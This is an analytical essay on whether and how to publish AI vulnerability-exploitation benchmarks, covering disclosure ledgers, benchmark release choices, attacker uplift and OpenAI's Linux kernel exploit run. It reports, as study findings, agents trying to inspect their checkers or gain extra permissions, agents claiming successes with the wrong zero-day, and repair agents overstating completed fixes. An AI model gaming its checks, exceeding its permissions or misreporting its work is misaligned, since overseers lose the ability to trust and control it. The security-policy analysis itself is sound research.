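Large teams can handle far more reports than small ones. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single release of Firefox, about ten times the number of security fixes it had been shipping each month in 2025. Mozilla has paid security staff, while two volunteers maintaining an image library in their evenings would struggle with a tenth as many. A single deadline for both is simple and easy to enforce, but much harder for the volunteers to meet. Anthropic tries to ease the burden by suggesting a patch where it can, and by allowing more time for fixes that are unusually hard to deploy or that require a change to an internet standard.

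Anthropic has also started to bypass the review queue with OSS Scanner, launched in October 2026, which regularly scans open-source projects that sign up and sends the results straight to their maintainers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, notes that no person checks these reports first. Maintainers get them sooner but have to weed out the false ones themselves. This seems fair for a project that has asked for it. A benchmark team has no such agreement with the projects whose code it tests, so it should check its reports before sending them. The new deadlines don't cover OSS Scanner's findings, and Zorz notes that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them.

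### Proving when a flaw was found

A finder who keeps a flaw secret for months may later want to show when they knew about it. Anthropic does this with *hashes*, which are short strings of characters that a hash function calculates from a document of any length. Anyone with the document can repeat the calculation and get the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different string. For a good hash function, nobody has published a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to write a different document that produces the same string.

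For each finding, Anthropic writes a file in a fixed format containing the project's name, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the proof of concept. It hashes the file with SHA-3-512, a standard function, and lists the result in a public ledger. This hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw. Hashing guesses at the file's contents wouldn't work either, because a guess would have to match the whole file exactly.

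Once the disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the string in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic must have had that exact text when the string first appeared.

A matching hash proves only that Anthropic had written down the flaw by the day outsiders could first see the hash. It doesn't show that the flaw is real. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each entry, but that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or listed the hash. Independent proof of the date requires a copy of the ledger saved at the time.

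Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Anthropic never deletes a hash. It marks withdrawn findings as withdrawn, so outsiders can count them. Before Anthropic reports a finding to the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and the date it was committed. After the report, Anthropic adds the severity and the date of discovery. It names the project only when the disclosure window closes, whereas the early notices that Project Zero introduced in 2025 name it sooner. Waiting gives attackers less of a hint about where to look, but it also leaves the software's users without an early warning.

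Benchmark makers could, with little effort, publish a hash of the report for each vulnerability they can't yet disclose. When CyberGym reported 34 zero-days, most had no patch, so readers had to take the number on trust. If the paper had included 34 hashes, readers could have checked each flaw against its hash as it became public.

### VulnCheck's criticism

A public ledger also makes missed deadlines visible. In June 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic launched its ledger, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the entries. His *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reports 10 unpublished findings that had passed the 90-day deadline and 168 more that would reach it within a month. Anthropic had revealed 27 fixed flaws at the launch and none since.

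Garrity also found that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw with a CVE number in Anthropic's first announcement about Mythos Preview, and gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them. Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports. The maintainers may have fixed those flaws independently, or someone else may have found them first, as happened with a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These cases give some support to Anthropic's later argument about rediscovery.

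Anthropic's policy seemed contradictory to Garrity. Anthropic promised to release details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was first, but elsewhere it promised to wait 45 days after a patch before releasing full technical details. The two statements are consistent if "details" means a short notice and "full technical details" means everything an attacker would want. Anthropic has since shortened the periods but kept the wording, so maintainers still have to guess how much it will publish on the day of the patch.

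Anthropic has since dealt with some of this. The dashboard now lists CVE-2026-4747 and dozens of other CVE records. The announcement of 16 November comes closest to addressing late publication, though it doesn't mention VulnCheck. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that some critical and high-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, but didn't say how many. It is giving the maintainers concerned 30 more days before it publishes those reports.

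Garrity's main complaint was therefore right, and it still applied five months later. Vendors will stop taking a deadline seriously if the finder keeps letting it pass. Anthropic had a reason to be lenient, because publishing more than a hundred unfixed flaws in one month could have exposed many users. But it could have announced the extensions when it granted them. Its new deadline for serious flaws is a third as long as the one it had trouble keeping, and the first reports under it fall due on 31 January 2027.

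## Deciding which parts of a benchmark to publish

Suppose the image library's users have had months to install the fix, and the benchmark's maker is ready to publish the task. The maker can release some parts and withhold others. The parts differ a lot in how much they help other researchers check the results and how much they would help an attacker.

### What each part offers

The vulnerability description is usually the safest part of a benchmark to publish, because attackers can often read nearly the same words in the CVE record. The main exception is a description that explains a flaw more clearly than the maintainer chose to. Other researchers need the description because an agent's score depends on how much information it received.

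Publishing the vulnerable program lets others run the test on exactly the same software. Lee and Brumley supply nine copies of V8 for each flaw in ExploitBench, five from before the fix and four from after it. An attacker could practise on such copies, or spend some time building their own.

Outsiders also need the checker, because a mistake in it can make every score wrong, as happened with the first version of CVE-Bench. A checker is of little use to a lone attacker, who can usually see whether an attack on their own copy worked, but it could be very useful to someone training a model to attack software. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Lee and Brumley point out that developers increasingly use benchmarks to supply these rewards, and they designed ExploitBench so that the same environment can be used for training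 and testing. That environment would be just as useful for training after every V8 user had installed the patches.

Researchers can use PoCs to test a benchmark's checker. For AnonVul, which hides the names of its programs, Yang and colleagues replayed a PoC for each flaw on the old and patched versions of the program, and the checker had to respond only to the old version. Anyone with the PoCs can repeat this test. How much a PoC helps an attacker depends on the kind of flaw. A PoC for a memory flaw may only crash the program, and turning the crash into an attack can take far more work. The obvious way to show that a business-logic flaw lets one user act as another is to do it, so the PoC is already close to an exploit.

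A reference exploit, which proves that a task is solvable, is the part of a benchmark an attacker would most want. As some indication of what one can be worth, Google's v8CTF programme offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw against the version of V8 then in use, even if the flaw is already public. According to Lee and Brumley, all 41 flaws in ExploitBench carry this reward. An exploit that works only on a version nobody still runs is worth much less.

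The prompts and the agent's software (the program that connects the model to its tools) help researchers work out why an agent succeeded. When Zhu and colleagues ran different agents on CVE-Bench with the same model, GPT-4o, one exploited 2.5% of the flaws and another up to 13%. Those percentages represent only one flaw and five flaws, but a reader who saw just the higher score might attribute to the model a result that was partly due to the software. ExploitBench's prompt, which Lee and Brumley print in full, would be of little use to an attacker because it is mostly a description of the test environment and instructions to check reasoning and keep trying.

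Run logs, which record each command the agent gave and its output, are the best protection against a misleading score. Lee and Brumley searched the logs of 615 runs for suspicious behaviour. They report 19 serious findings of agents trying to inspect the checker or gain extra permissions, and two of agents trying to write files where they shouldn't. None of these attempts earned credit. But the log of a successful attack contains the exploit, and even a failed attack's log may contain most of one. In the ExploitGym paper, Wang and colleagues warn that skilled attackers could complete an agent's partial attack.

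While flaws remain unfixed, a detailed breakdown of benchmark results can reveal information useful to attackers, but an overall score does not. Zhang and colleagues list how many vulnerabilities the agents found in each of MobileCyBench's 13 apps, although maintainers had patched only 7 of the 23 new vulnerabilities. An attacker could use the list to decide which apps to search first. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of automatic repair, was more careful with unfixed flaws. For these, its public materials give only the type of weakness, the rule for confirming a flaw, and the combined results.

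### What six benchmarks released

| Benchmark | Published | Not published | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Data and code, with an environment, PoC and patch for each flaw | PoCs for new flaws, until a patch or 90 days | Developers had patched every flaw at least three months earlier |
| CVE-Bench | Data and code, with one reference exploit as an example | The other 39 reference exploits, as far as the paper shows | The flaws, exploits and software were already public |
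| ExploitGym | A GitHub repository; each task comes with the program, a PoC, a description and the patch | Material on new flaws, until a patch or 90 days | Every flaw had an upstream patch |
| ExploitBench | Code, environments, the prompt, and logs from public models | Logs from Claude Mythos Preview | Patches were available |
| MobileCyBench | Code, 13 apps, 495 checks and 5 reference flaws | Agents' exploits and logs; the remaining reference flaws, until fixes ship | The withheld parts would give an attacker a working exploit |
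| AnonVul | A PoC for every task | Nothing named | The flaws and their fixes were public |

Most of these reasons depend on the flaws being public and patched, which is a good reason to publish the old program but a weaker one to publish something new. Zhu and colleagues rely on the exploits already being public, but when they found no public PoC for a flaw, they worked out an exploit from the description and any patches, so some of their 40 exploits were probably new. Publishing only one example largely avoids this problem, but outsiders who want to confirm that the other 39 tasks are solvable have to write their own exploits or find public ones.

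ExploitGym has no complete set of reference exploits to publish or withhold. Wang and colleagues have a GitHub repository for the benchmark, and the paper includes a shortened account of one successful attack.

AnonVul's newest flaws had been public for about seven months when the paper appeared in October 2026, and all of them had fixes. This reduces the risk of publishing its PoCs, which are so close to exploits that the release looks the boldest. The greater risk is to the benchmark itself. Yang and colleagues hid product names so that agents couldn't recognise the flaws, but a model trained on the published PoCs might recognise the tasks anyway. The paper even reveals some of the disguises, such as "operations-console" for Graylog, a log management program. The team has accepted a shorter useful life for the benchmark so that other people can test its checkers, which is sensible if the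 team keeps adding new flaws.

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to be more cautious, because most of their new flaws were unpatched. But without the agents' exploits, some of their claims are hard to verify. For example, they edited five of the checks that agents had triggered after the scored runs, and they report that no edit made a check accept more than before. Outsiders can read the checks but can't replay the original attacks against them. The team also cites Cybench and BountyBench as precedents for releasing the benchmark at all. Those precedents date from 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker, so they carry less weight now.

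Lee and Brumley promise ExploitBench logs only from the eight public models, which is a clever compromise. In the main experiment, none of these models managed to run code of its choice, so their logs should contain no complete exploit of that kind. Mythos Preview did so with 18 flaws. Unfortunately, without its logs, readers can examine the weaker results closely but have to take Mythos Preview's, the most important, on trust.

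*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested agents on ExploitBench and released none of the exploits they generated. Withholding them hinders verification less here because the benchmark is public, so anyone who doubts the results can rerun the tests.

### The prompt withheld in 2024

In April 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues reported that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their CVE descriptions, but only 7% without them. The other models they tried exploited none. The team withheld the agent's prompt at OpenAI's request but offered to share it with people who asked.

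The result drew wide attention but also doubts. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that public exploits existed for many of the flaws, and that an agent with web access might have found them. If so, the study had measured GPT-4's ability to search the web and follow instructions, which is much less alarming than an ability to write exploits. Full run logs, unlike the prompt alone, might have settled this because they would have shown which pages the agent opened.

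The secrecy probably had little lasting benefit. The agent was a short program around a model that anyone could pay to use, so a competent attacker could have written another prompt. Within about two years, Wang and colleagues were testing models on ExploitGym with the AI companies' own coding tools and the same brief prompt for nearly every model. Withholding the prompt may have kept less skilled people from copying the agent for a few months, which has some value, but it also made a striking claim harder for readers to judge.

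Three of the four researchers later helped make CVE-Bench and were more open that time. Zhu and colleagues published the data and code and put the agents' prompts in an appendix. The agents included a newer system from Fang's group that used teams of agents. The paper also acknowledges that the group's 2024 tests were limited because they covered few vulnerabilities and only one kind of attack for each.

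### Why an agent is harder to release than an exploit

An ordinary exploit attacks one target, so its author can tell the maintainer, wait for a patch, and even wait for users to install it before publishing. Happe and colleagues argue that this kind of responsible disclosure is "practically infeasible" for agents. An agent has a general goal and a broad set of tools, and it works out how to attack whatever program its user chooses. They compare building one to teaching students how to break into systems. Nobody can list every program the agent might attack, so its author doesn't know which maintainers to notify, and no patch will make the agent safe.

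An agent can also become more dangerous after its release, because users can replace the model inside it. Happe and colleagues give the example of Cochise, an agent that two of them built. Its success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with models released from around November 2025, so an earlier safety review would have greatly underestimated what it could soon do. They add that an author can't reasonably be blamed for abilities that nobody could have foreseen.

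*Ulysses* (2026) describes an agent that writes exploits for web applications, and it shows both sides of this argument. The researchers tested the agent on flaws whose public advisories included no exploit, and they privately sent every exploit it generated to the affected software's maintainers. Disclosure worked normally because each flaw had a maintainer. The agent itself is open source, and the researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to find flaws for malicious purposes. They ask people to use it only for research, and only on code that they own or have permission to examine.

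But researchers have published general-purpose security tools such as fuzzers for decades, and no one expected them to warn every maintainer whose program a fuzzer might crash. Happe and colleagues recognise this and answer that older tools had limits that agents lack. A fuzzer can find unexpected flaws but only reports them. Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit, makes exploits easy to use but contains a fixed collection of them. An agent can both find and exploit a flaw, and a beginner can run it. This is a fair answer, but it depends on how capable the agent is, and a weak agent may be no more worrying than a fuzzer.

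"Practically infeasible" is also too strong. An agent's developer can run the agent on the most widely used software, report what it finds and delay the release while maintainers fix those flaws. Google does something similar when it runs its own fuzzers on important open-source projects, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. This can't protect every program, and it is hard to say how long the delay should last. It is also expensive, perhaps too expensive for a university group. But it would protect many of the people the agent could otherwise harm.

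The benefit of withholding an agent depends on how much its software adds to the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o exploited five flaws with better software, up from one. On ExploitBench, switching to OpenAI's own coding tool raised the number of flaws through which GPT-5.5 could run its own code from zero to one, whereas Mythos Preview managed 18 with no special software. When Lee and Brumley gave the agents automatic coaching, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage of attack on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that stage on only 8 instead of 16. In these results, the choice of model matters more than the software. The same software can also help one model and hinder another, so an author who tests it with a single model learns little about the risk.

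If so, controls on the model should be more effective than keeping the agent secret. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898 flaws with OpenAI's filters switched off for approved research. When Wang and colleagues switched the default filters back on, the filters blocked the agent before it had used any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it made no progress towards an exploit. That test used ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try others. It also provides no evidence about open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Happe and colleagues point out that users can bypass or remove the safeguards in those models.

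The distinction between exploits and agents is useful to benchmark makers because a benchmark may contain both. The image library task has one maintainer and one patch, so ordinary disclosure rules fit its PoC and its reference exploit. Those rules don't fit the agent's software. Nor do they fit a collection of hundreds of tasks with automatic checkers, because it could help train a model to attack programs that appear nowhere in the benchmark. Waiting for patches doesn't reduce that risk, so a maker has to ask how much the collection adds to the training material already available.

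Happe and colleagues recommend that authors test their agents with at least two models and name the exact versions. They also want authors to publish a safety review covering the actions the software refuses, those it can't prevent, and how somebody might modify it. Other researchers would learn more from such a review than from a request to use the agent properly, though the review won't stop an attacker.

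### Delay

Delaying publication protects people who will eventually install the fix, and a benchmark's maker can set a different date for each part. *P2Patch*, for example, describes gaps in official fixes, where some inputs still triggered the flaw. Nine of these gaps were still open in the latest code, so the researchers reported them to the eight affected projects and are withholding the files that trigger them until each project ships a fix. They released the inputs for gaps that current versions had already closed. Readers can therefore check some of the evidence now and, if the projects ship fixes, the rest later.

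Delaying publication restricts independent checking less than any other safeguard, because the restriction is temporary. But a delay that ends only when the vulnerability is fixed may never end if the project has no active maintainer.

### Restricted access

Happe and colleagues favour "structured access" for models with strong attacking abilities, where people use the model through the company's service. The company can then check who they are, record what they do and end their access. This works less well for a benchmark's files. Once someone has downloaded the image library task, its maker can't see what they do with it or stop them passing it on. The maker could keep the files and let other researchers submit agents for testing, but those researchers would have to trust that the test was run properly.

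AI companies' own reports of abuse show that attackers get past checks on users. The checks also sometimes block defenders. Happe and colleagues give the example of a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The staff investigating the break-in first turned to Anthropic's Claude Opus, which refused to help because of its security safeguards, so they used an open-weight model instead.

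Restrictions on models can also prevent people from verifying a benchmark whose files are all public. In an extra AnonVul experiment, the provider's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra. On MobileCyBench, Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4% of its runs, even though Zhang and colleagues had Anthropic's approval for security work. ExploitGym's highest score came from Mythos Preview, which the team tested in collaboration with Anthropic. The public couldn't use that model at the time, so even a reader with every ExploitGym file couldn't have repeated the tests.

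Restricting a benchmark's files adds to the maker's conflict of interest, because the maker then decides who may check the results. The maker could reduce this conflict by letting someone else, such as a conference or a government institute, choose a few reviewers. Sharing the full logs with even two independent experts would have answered many of the doubts about the 2024 study.

### Held-out tasks

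A benchmark's maker can publish some tasks and keep the rest private for testing. Like keeping the whole set private, this mainly protects the validity of the score. It also keeps some working material from attackers, though they could often rebuild it if the flaws are old and public.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive skills, makes held-out tasks more effective by inserting new flaws into real open-source programs instead of using public vulnerabilities. The flaws cover 185 types of weakness. They have no published fixes that could appear in a model's training data, and users of the real programs don't have them. This makes it possible to release part of the set for others to examine while holding back the rest. The tasks may be less realistic, however, because an inserted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that a programmer overlooked for years.

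Outsiders can check the method on the published tasks but have to trust that the hidden ones are similar. They can at least compare scores on the two parts. If older models score about the same on both, but a new model scores much higher on the published part, the new model has probably trained on it.

Withholding parts of a benchmark makes its results hardest to check when every real target is private. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses a collection of nonpublic vulnerabilities, which its researchers reported privately. They withhold the private targets, exploit instructions, patches and raw logs, and acknowledge that this limits how far others can rerun the study. Readers therefore have little to rely on besides the researchers' account.

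### Marker strings and licences

A canary string is a long random sequence that a benchmark's maker puts in every file. AI companies can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. Researchers can also test whether a model can complete the string, which would be strong evidence that it had trained on the files. Including the string doesn't make the benchmark harder to check independently, so makers have little reason to leave it out.

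The marker offers limited protection. A company can ignore it, and people who copy a solution into a blog post often leave it out. A model that can't complete the string may still have learned the answers. The original CVE record and patch don't carry the marker, and it doesn't stop an attacker who downloads the files.

A licence could forbid using a benchmark for attacks or for training models. Criminals would ignore the licence, but an AI company with lawyers might obey a ban on training. That ban would be hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. A badly worded ban could also deter honest researchers who want to test a new agent or improve a defence. Kang and colleagues note that ExploitBench uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code.

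Benchmark makers also have to respect the licences of the software they use. Zhang and colleagues checked that the licence of each app in MobileCyBench allowed them to take the app apart, look for vulnerabilities and distribute modified copies. Many commercial licences forbid all three, so a team that built a similar benchmark from commercial apps might be able to publish its scores but not the programs others would need to check them.

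## Judging whether published tasks help attackers

An attacker who downloads the image library task probably already has the CVE record, the patch and an AI model. The benchmark's maker has to judge how much more the attacker can do by also having the task.

### The attacker with and without the package

Suppose an attacker with only public material and the best model they can get has probability p₀ of building a working exploit for one flaw, and probability p₁ if they also have the task package. The package's contribution is the difference, p₁ − p₀. If p₀ is 90%, a package that makes success certain adds only 10 percentage points.

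KEX-bench's runs with and without a PoC come closest to measuring both probabilities. The PoC raised the best agent's success rate from 33% to 69%. Publishing a PoC could help attackers that much only if they can't get it elsewhere.

A hint about where the flaw is in the source code may help attackers much less. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* tested GPT-6 Sol on attack tasks with and without such hints. With the hint, the score rose in one of seven matched pairs of attempts, fell in two and stayed the same in four. Seven pairs are too few to rule out a useful effect, but the results show nothing like the jump in KEX-bench.

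The value of p₀ also depends on the model, and it can change within months. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, all of which Mozilla patched in the next version. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times. These exploits attacked only the engine, not the whole browser, and several may have used the same flaw. Even so, an estimate of p₀ made with Opus 4.6 would have been badly wrong for Mythos Preview.

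A package should help models of intermediate ability most, because a very strong model can exploit the flaw without it and a very weak one can't exploit the flaw even with it. In KEX-bench, the PoC raised the average success rate by 15 points. The strongest agent gained the most, at 36 points, which suggests that models were not yet strong enough for a PoC to stop helping.

A published task can do harm in three ways. Attackers can use it against people who haven't installed the patch, developers can train attack agents on it, and attackers can learn from the published results which methods work. Delaying publication to give users time to patch reduces only the first harm.

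### Direct use against unpatched systems

Attackers exploit very few of the flaws already available to them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a July study in which VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with help from AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), roughly the same share as for all vulnerabilities in that period. Of 126 vulnerabilities with CVE records from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, attackers had exploited one.

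With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. It could also rise, since many of these flaws were new and attackers sometimes start exploiting a flaw years later. More importantly, Garrity counted flaws by how people had found them and didn't compare those that had a public exploit with those that didn't, so the study can't show the effect of publishing an exploit.

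According to VulnCheck, attackers began using roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, a number Poireault describes as steady. Meanwhile, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August by Google's count, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). If attackers had been short of flaws, early attacks should have risen with disclosures. They seem to be short of something else, perhaps time or motivation. If so, publishing a package for one more patched flaw in an image library would rarely change what they do.

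In Google's own data, by contrast, attacks on n-days more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. The numbers are small, but they run through August, while VulnCheck's stop in June, so VulnCheck's steady figure may already be out of date.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reviews economists' work on the broader question of whether disclosing flaws does more good than harm. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. In a 2019 model by Taylor Canann, disclosure helps only if zero-days are so cheap that attackers will strike anyway and enough users install the patches. AI strengthens the case for openness on the first condition by making zero-days cheaper, but it doesn't lead more users to install patches.

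Both of these concern disclosure of the flaw. A benchmark maker usually works with a flaw that is already public, and has to decide whether to publish a new proof of concept (PoC) or a working environment. On that question, the worms of 2001 show only that attackers will use ready-made code when they have it.

### Training attack agents

Someone who wants to train a model to attack software needs many tasks with automatic checkers. They could already get many of these from ARVO. Most of CyberGym's vulnerabilities came from ARVO, so CyberGym adds less to the supply of training tasks than its size suggests. ExploitGym probably adds more, because its checkers confirm that the agent broke in, while ARVO can confirm only that a program crashed.

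Large AI companies can build such collections themselves. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades each run's worst crash on a five-level scale. The collection has around 7,000 starting points, which makes it several times the size of any benchmark discussed so far. Anthropic uses it for testing, but anyone able to build it could presumably also train on it.

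A published collection of tasks most helps people who have enough computing power to train a model but not enough staff to build hundreds of environments. They include university teams working on defence and developers nobody has vetted. The same tasks can also train a model to repair flaws, if the checker tests patches as well as attacks.

None of the benchmark papers tests how much better a model becomes at attacking other software after training on the benchmark's tasks. A team could test this by training one copy of a model on the published tasks and another on ARVO alone, then comparing them on flaws that neither had seen. But if the training worked, the team would have made a more dangerous model and would have to keep it contained.

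### Results that show attackers what works

An attacker can use a table of scores to choose a model. In the five nonpublic software environments in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average attack score, 0.600 out of 1. GLM-5.3 scored 0.593 and Kimi K3 scored 0.519, and both come from Chinese developers that have usually released their models' weights. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.133. The ranking is rough because each average is based on nine or ten comparisons from a few programs. An attacker could still conclude that a model whose use no company monitors might do about as well as Opus 5.

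Published scores show attackers which models are best at exploiting vulnerabilities, even if the task packages are withheld. But attackers could learn this in a few days by trying several models themselves, so the scores save them only a little effort. Defenders need the information more, since most of them don't regularly attempt exploits. Publishing scores is therefore fairly easy to justify.

Publishing a detailed account of a successful method is harder to justify than publishing a score. In November 2026, OpenAI had to decide how much detail to publish after the largest run of this kind that any company has described.

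### OpenAI's Linux run

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that would give an ordinary user complete control of a computer. The agents used a security model that OpenAI had not yet released. Markovic (2026) gives the results of each stage in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*.

One group of agents chose the parts of the kernel most worth checking, about 7% of the code. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 (75%) in 30 hours. A further group worked on the most promising of these and wrote 1,169 exploits that gave complete control. Many exploits used the same flaw as another, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

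The 30 hours covers only the work of reproducing flaws, although The Hacker News' headline applies it to the exploits. The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws with a confirmed exploit. These figures exclude the wages of the people who built the system and of the security researchers who review every exploit and patch before OpenAI reports a flaw. That is still very cheap per exploit, since hacking contests pay between $20,000 and $70,000 for a comparable one, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

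The agents searched the latest version of the kernel rather than working from a list of public vulnerabilities, so most of the flaws they found had not been fixed. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were under public discussion. Linux developers discuss most fixes on open mailing lists, so some of that discussion may have followed OpenAI's own reports. A third is therefore better read as an upper limit on the share that was public before the run.

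OpenAI published the counts, the cost and a general description of the stages, and said that the agents had used at least ten attack techniques that were new to its researchers. It also generated a patch for each of the 948 flaws. Markovic reports that OpenAI withheld the technical details for safety reasons, which is sensible while many of the flaws remain open. However, outsiders cannot check the headline number, and an earlier run gave some reason to want a check. The agents claimed 200 successes in that run, but human reviewers found that 20 of those had used a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent test for this.

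### Whether cheap exploits make a published task matter less

The run could support two opposite conclusions about benchmarks. One is that published tasks give attackers little help, because a model can already write its own exploits for $1,279 each. The other is that every public record has become more dangerous, because a model that can write exploits without one must be able to do so even more easily from a record with a patch attached.

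As models improve, an attacker's chance of exploiting a flaw without the published task package (p₀) rises towards the chance with it (p₁). The package then adds less risk, even though the total danger from the flaw grows. Withholding the package therefore prevents a smaller share of a larger harm, and faster patching does more good than keeping the task secret.

The price gives a rough idea of how much a package could save an attacker. With a model as good as OpenAI's, finding a ready-made Linux exploit would save about $1,279. Finding only a PoC would save less, since the agents usually made those themselves. The figure is an average over the flaws that were successfully exploited, so an attacker who needs one particular flaw might pay and get nothing. That attacker would also be less interested in old flaws, because an exploit for the image library works only where nobody has installed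 the update, while a zero-day exploit works on every machine with the affected software.

But most attackers don't have that model. For someone with a weaker one, a working exploit may be worth closer to the contest prize. In June, OpenAI announced 24 exploits of this kind from an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Hacker News. The October run used a more elaborate system and probably a much larger budget, so the jump from 24 to 948 doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone. It does show that the best private results can be far ahead of what attackers can do at the time. A benchmark maker should therefore estimate p₀ with models that attackers can get, and shouldn't cite an unreleased model as proof that a package is harmless.

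### What still stops an attacker

A success in a benchmark can depend on conditions that real targets lack. In ExploitGym, switching on each program's standard defences cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45. Most of the 157 exploits would have needed more work, or a different flaw, to threaten anyone with an ordinary, up-to-date configuration.

OpenAI's agents faced the standard protections of a common Linux system and still succeeded with 948 flaws, so these defences don't stop a stronger model that can choose among many targets. Stricter defences do better. OpenNET reports that 21 of the exploits for complete control worked in the hardened environment of Google's kernelCTF, along with 25 that leak information. These figures don't give a success rate, because we don't know how many exploits OpenAI tried there. All of kernelCTF's human and AI-assisted contestants produced 26 successful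 exploits for complete control in 2026, so 21 is impressive, but it is far fewer than 948.

All of those Linux exploits also require the attacker to be running a program on the computer already. A real intruder has to get in first and then avoid being noticed, and exploitation benchmarks mostly leave these steps out.

Filters on commercial models are a separate barrier, and in ExploitGym they kept GPT-5.5 from making any progress. Even a complete task package would be nearly useless to an attacker who depends on that service and uses ordinary prompts. Open-weight models can run without such filters, so the filters protect people only while open-weight models are clearly worse at attacking. The scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 suggest that the difference may already be small on some tasks.

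### What defenders gain

Defenders gain a lot from AI that finds flaws, but most of that gain doesn't require anyone to publish a benchmark task. OpenAI's 948 patches are one example. In another, the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that another firm, Wiz, found the flaw independently, and that the maintainers, Cloudflare and others worked for about two months so that protections would be ready before disclosure.

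A published task lets outsiders check a company's claims about its model and lets a small software project test a repair agent before trusting it. ExploitGym's comparison with defences on and off is more directly useful because it gives administrators a concrete reason to leave those defences on. They can act on the result without having the tasks, but they have better grounds for believing it if other researchers can repeat the test.

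Repair agents need testing. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* compares attack and repair on 209 public memory flaws. It counted an attack as successful if the agent's input triggered the flaw, and a repair as successful if it stopped the observable effects of the existing attack.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Repairs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 of 209 | 178 of 209 |
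| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Two of the three agents were better at attacking than at repair. The third, GPT-5.3-Codex, was better at repair, but the difference could be due to chance. In the five nonpublic environments, average attack scores were higher than average repair scores in three and lower in two.

Those environments contain four flaws the researchers had investigated themselves and one program they altered for the purpose. The study's great strength is that some of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and had no public advisory or fix to copy. But the researchers chose software they already knew well, and attack and repair are scored differently, so a higher attack score doesn't necessarily mean that attacking was easier. Comparing the public and nonpublic results also can't show how much public information helped, because the tasks, agents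 and scoring all differed.

The clearest warning for defenders is that a repair can stop the original exploit but not others. The researchers looked at 524 points during the defenders' work when the original exploit had stopped working. At 92 of them (18%), another exploit they tried still succeeded. Some of these repairs were unfinished, so the rate for submitted patches could be lower. Agents were also overconfident. Of the 12 nonpublic repairs that an agent described as complete, 9 scored below full marks.

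In a separate test, an attacking agent could read each new patch and respond. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but it also won whenever a patch broke the program or failed to compile. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so the total doesn't show how often the attacker got around a working patch.

A good repair benchmark should include several different attacks on each flaw, but publishing them makes the package more useful to attackers. Releasing the extra attacks only to a few reviewers, or only after a long delay, would be better here than releasing everything at once.

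### A model of who gets access first

Landolt and colleagues model the balance between attackers and defenders as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. An AI company decides how many weeks defenders get a new AI model before attackers can use it. The company can also release the model to everyone immediately or to nobody. The game is about releasing AI models, but its reasoning also helps with releasing benchmarks.

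Every week, the attacker and the defender can each attempt one step on one flaw. The attacker has to discover the flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to discover it, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users install the patch gradually after it ships, and the attacker can study it instead of working from scratch.

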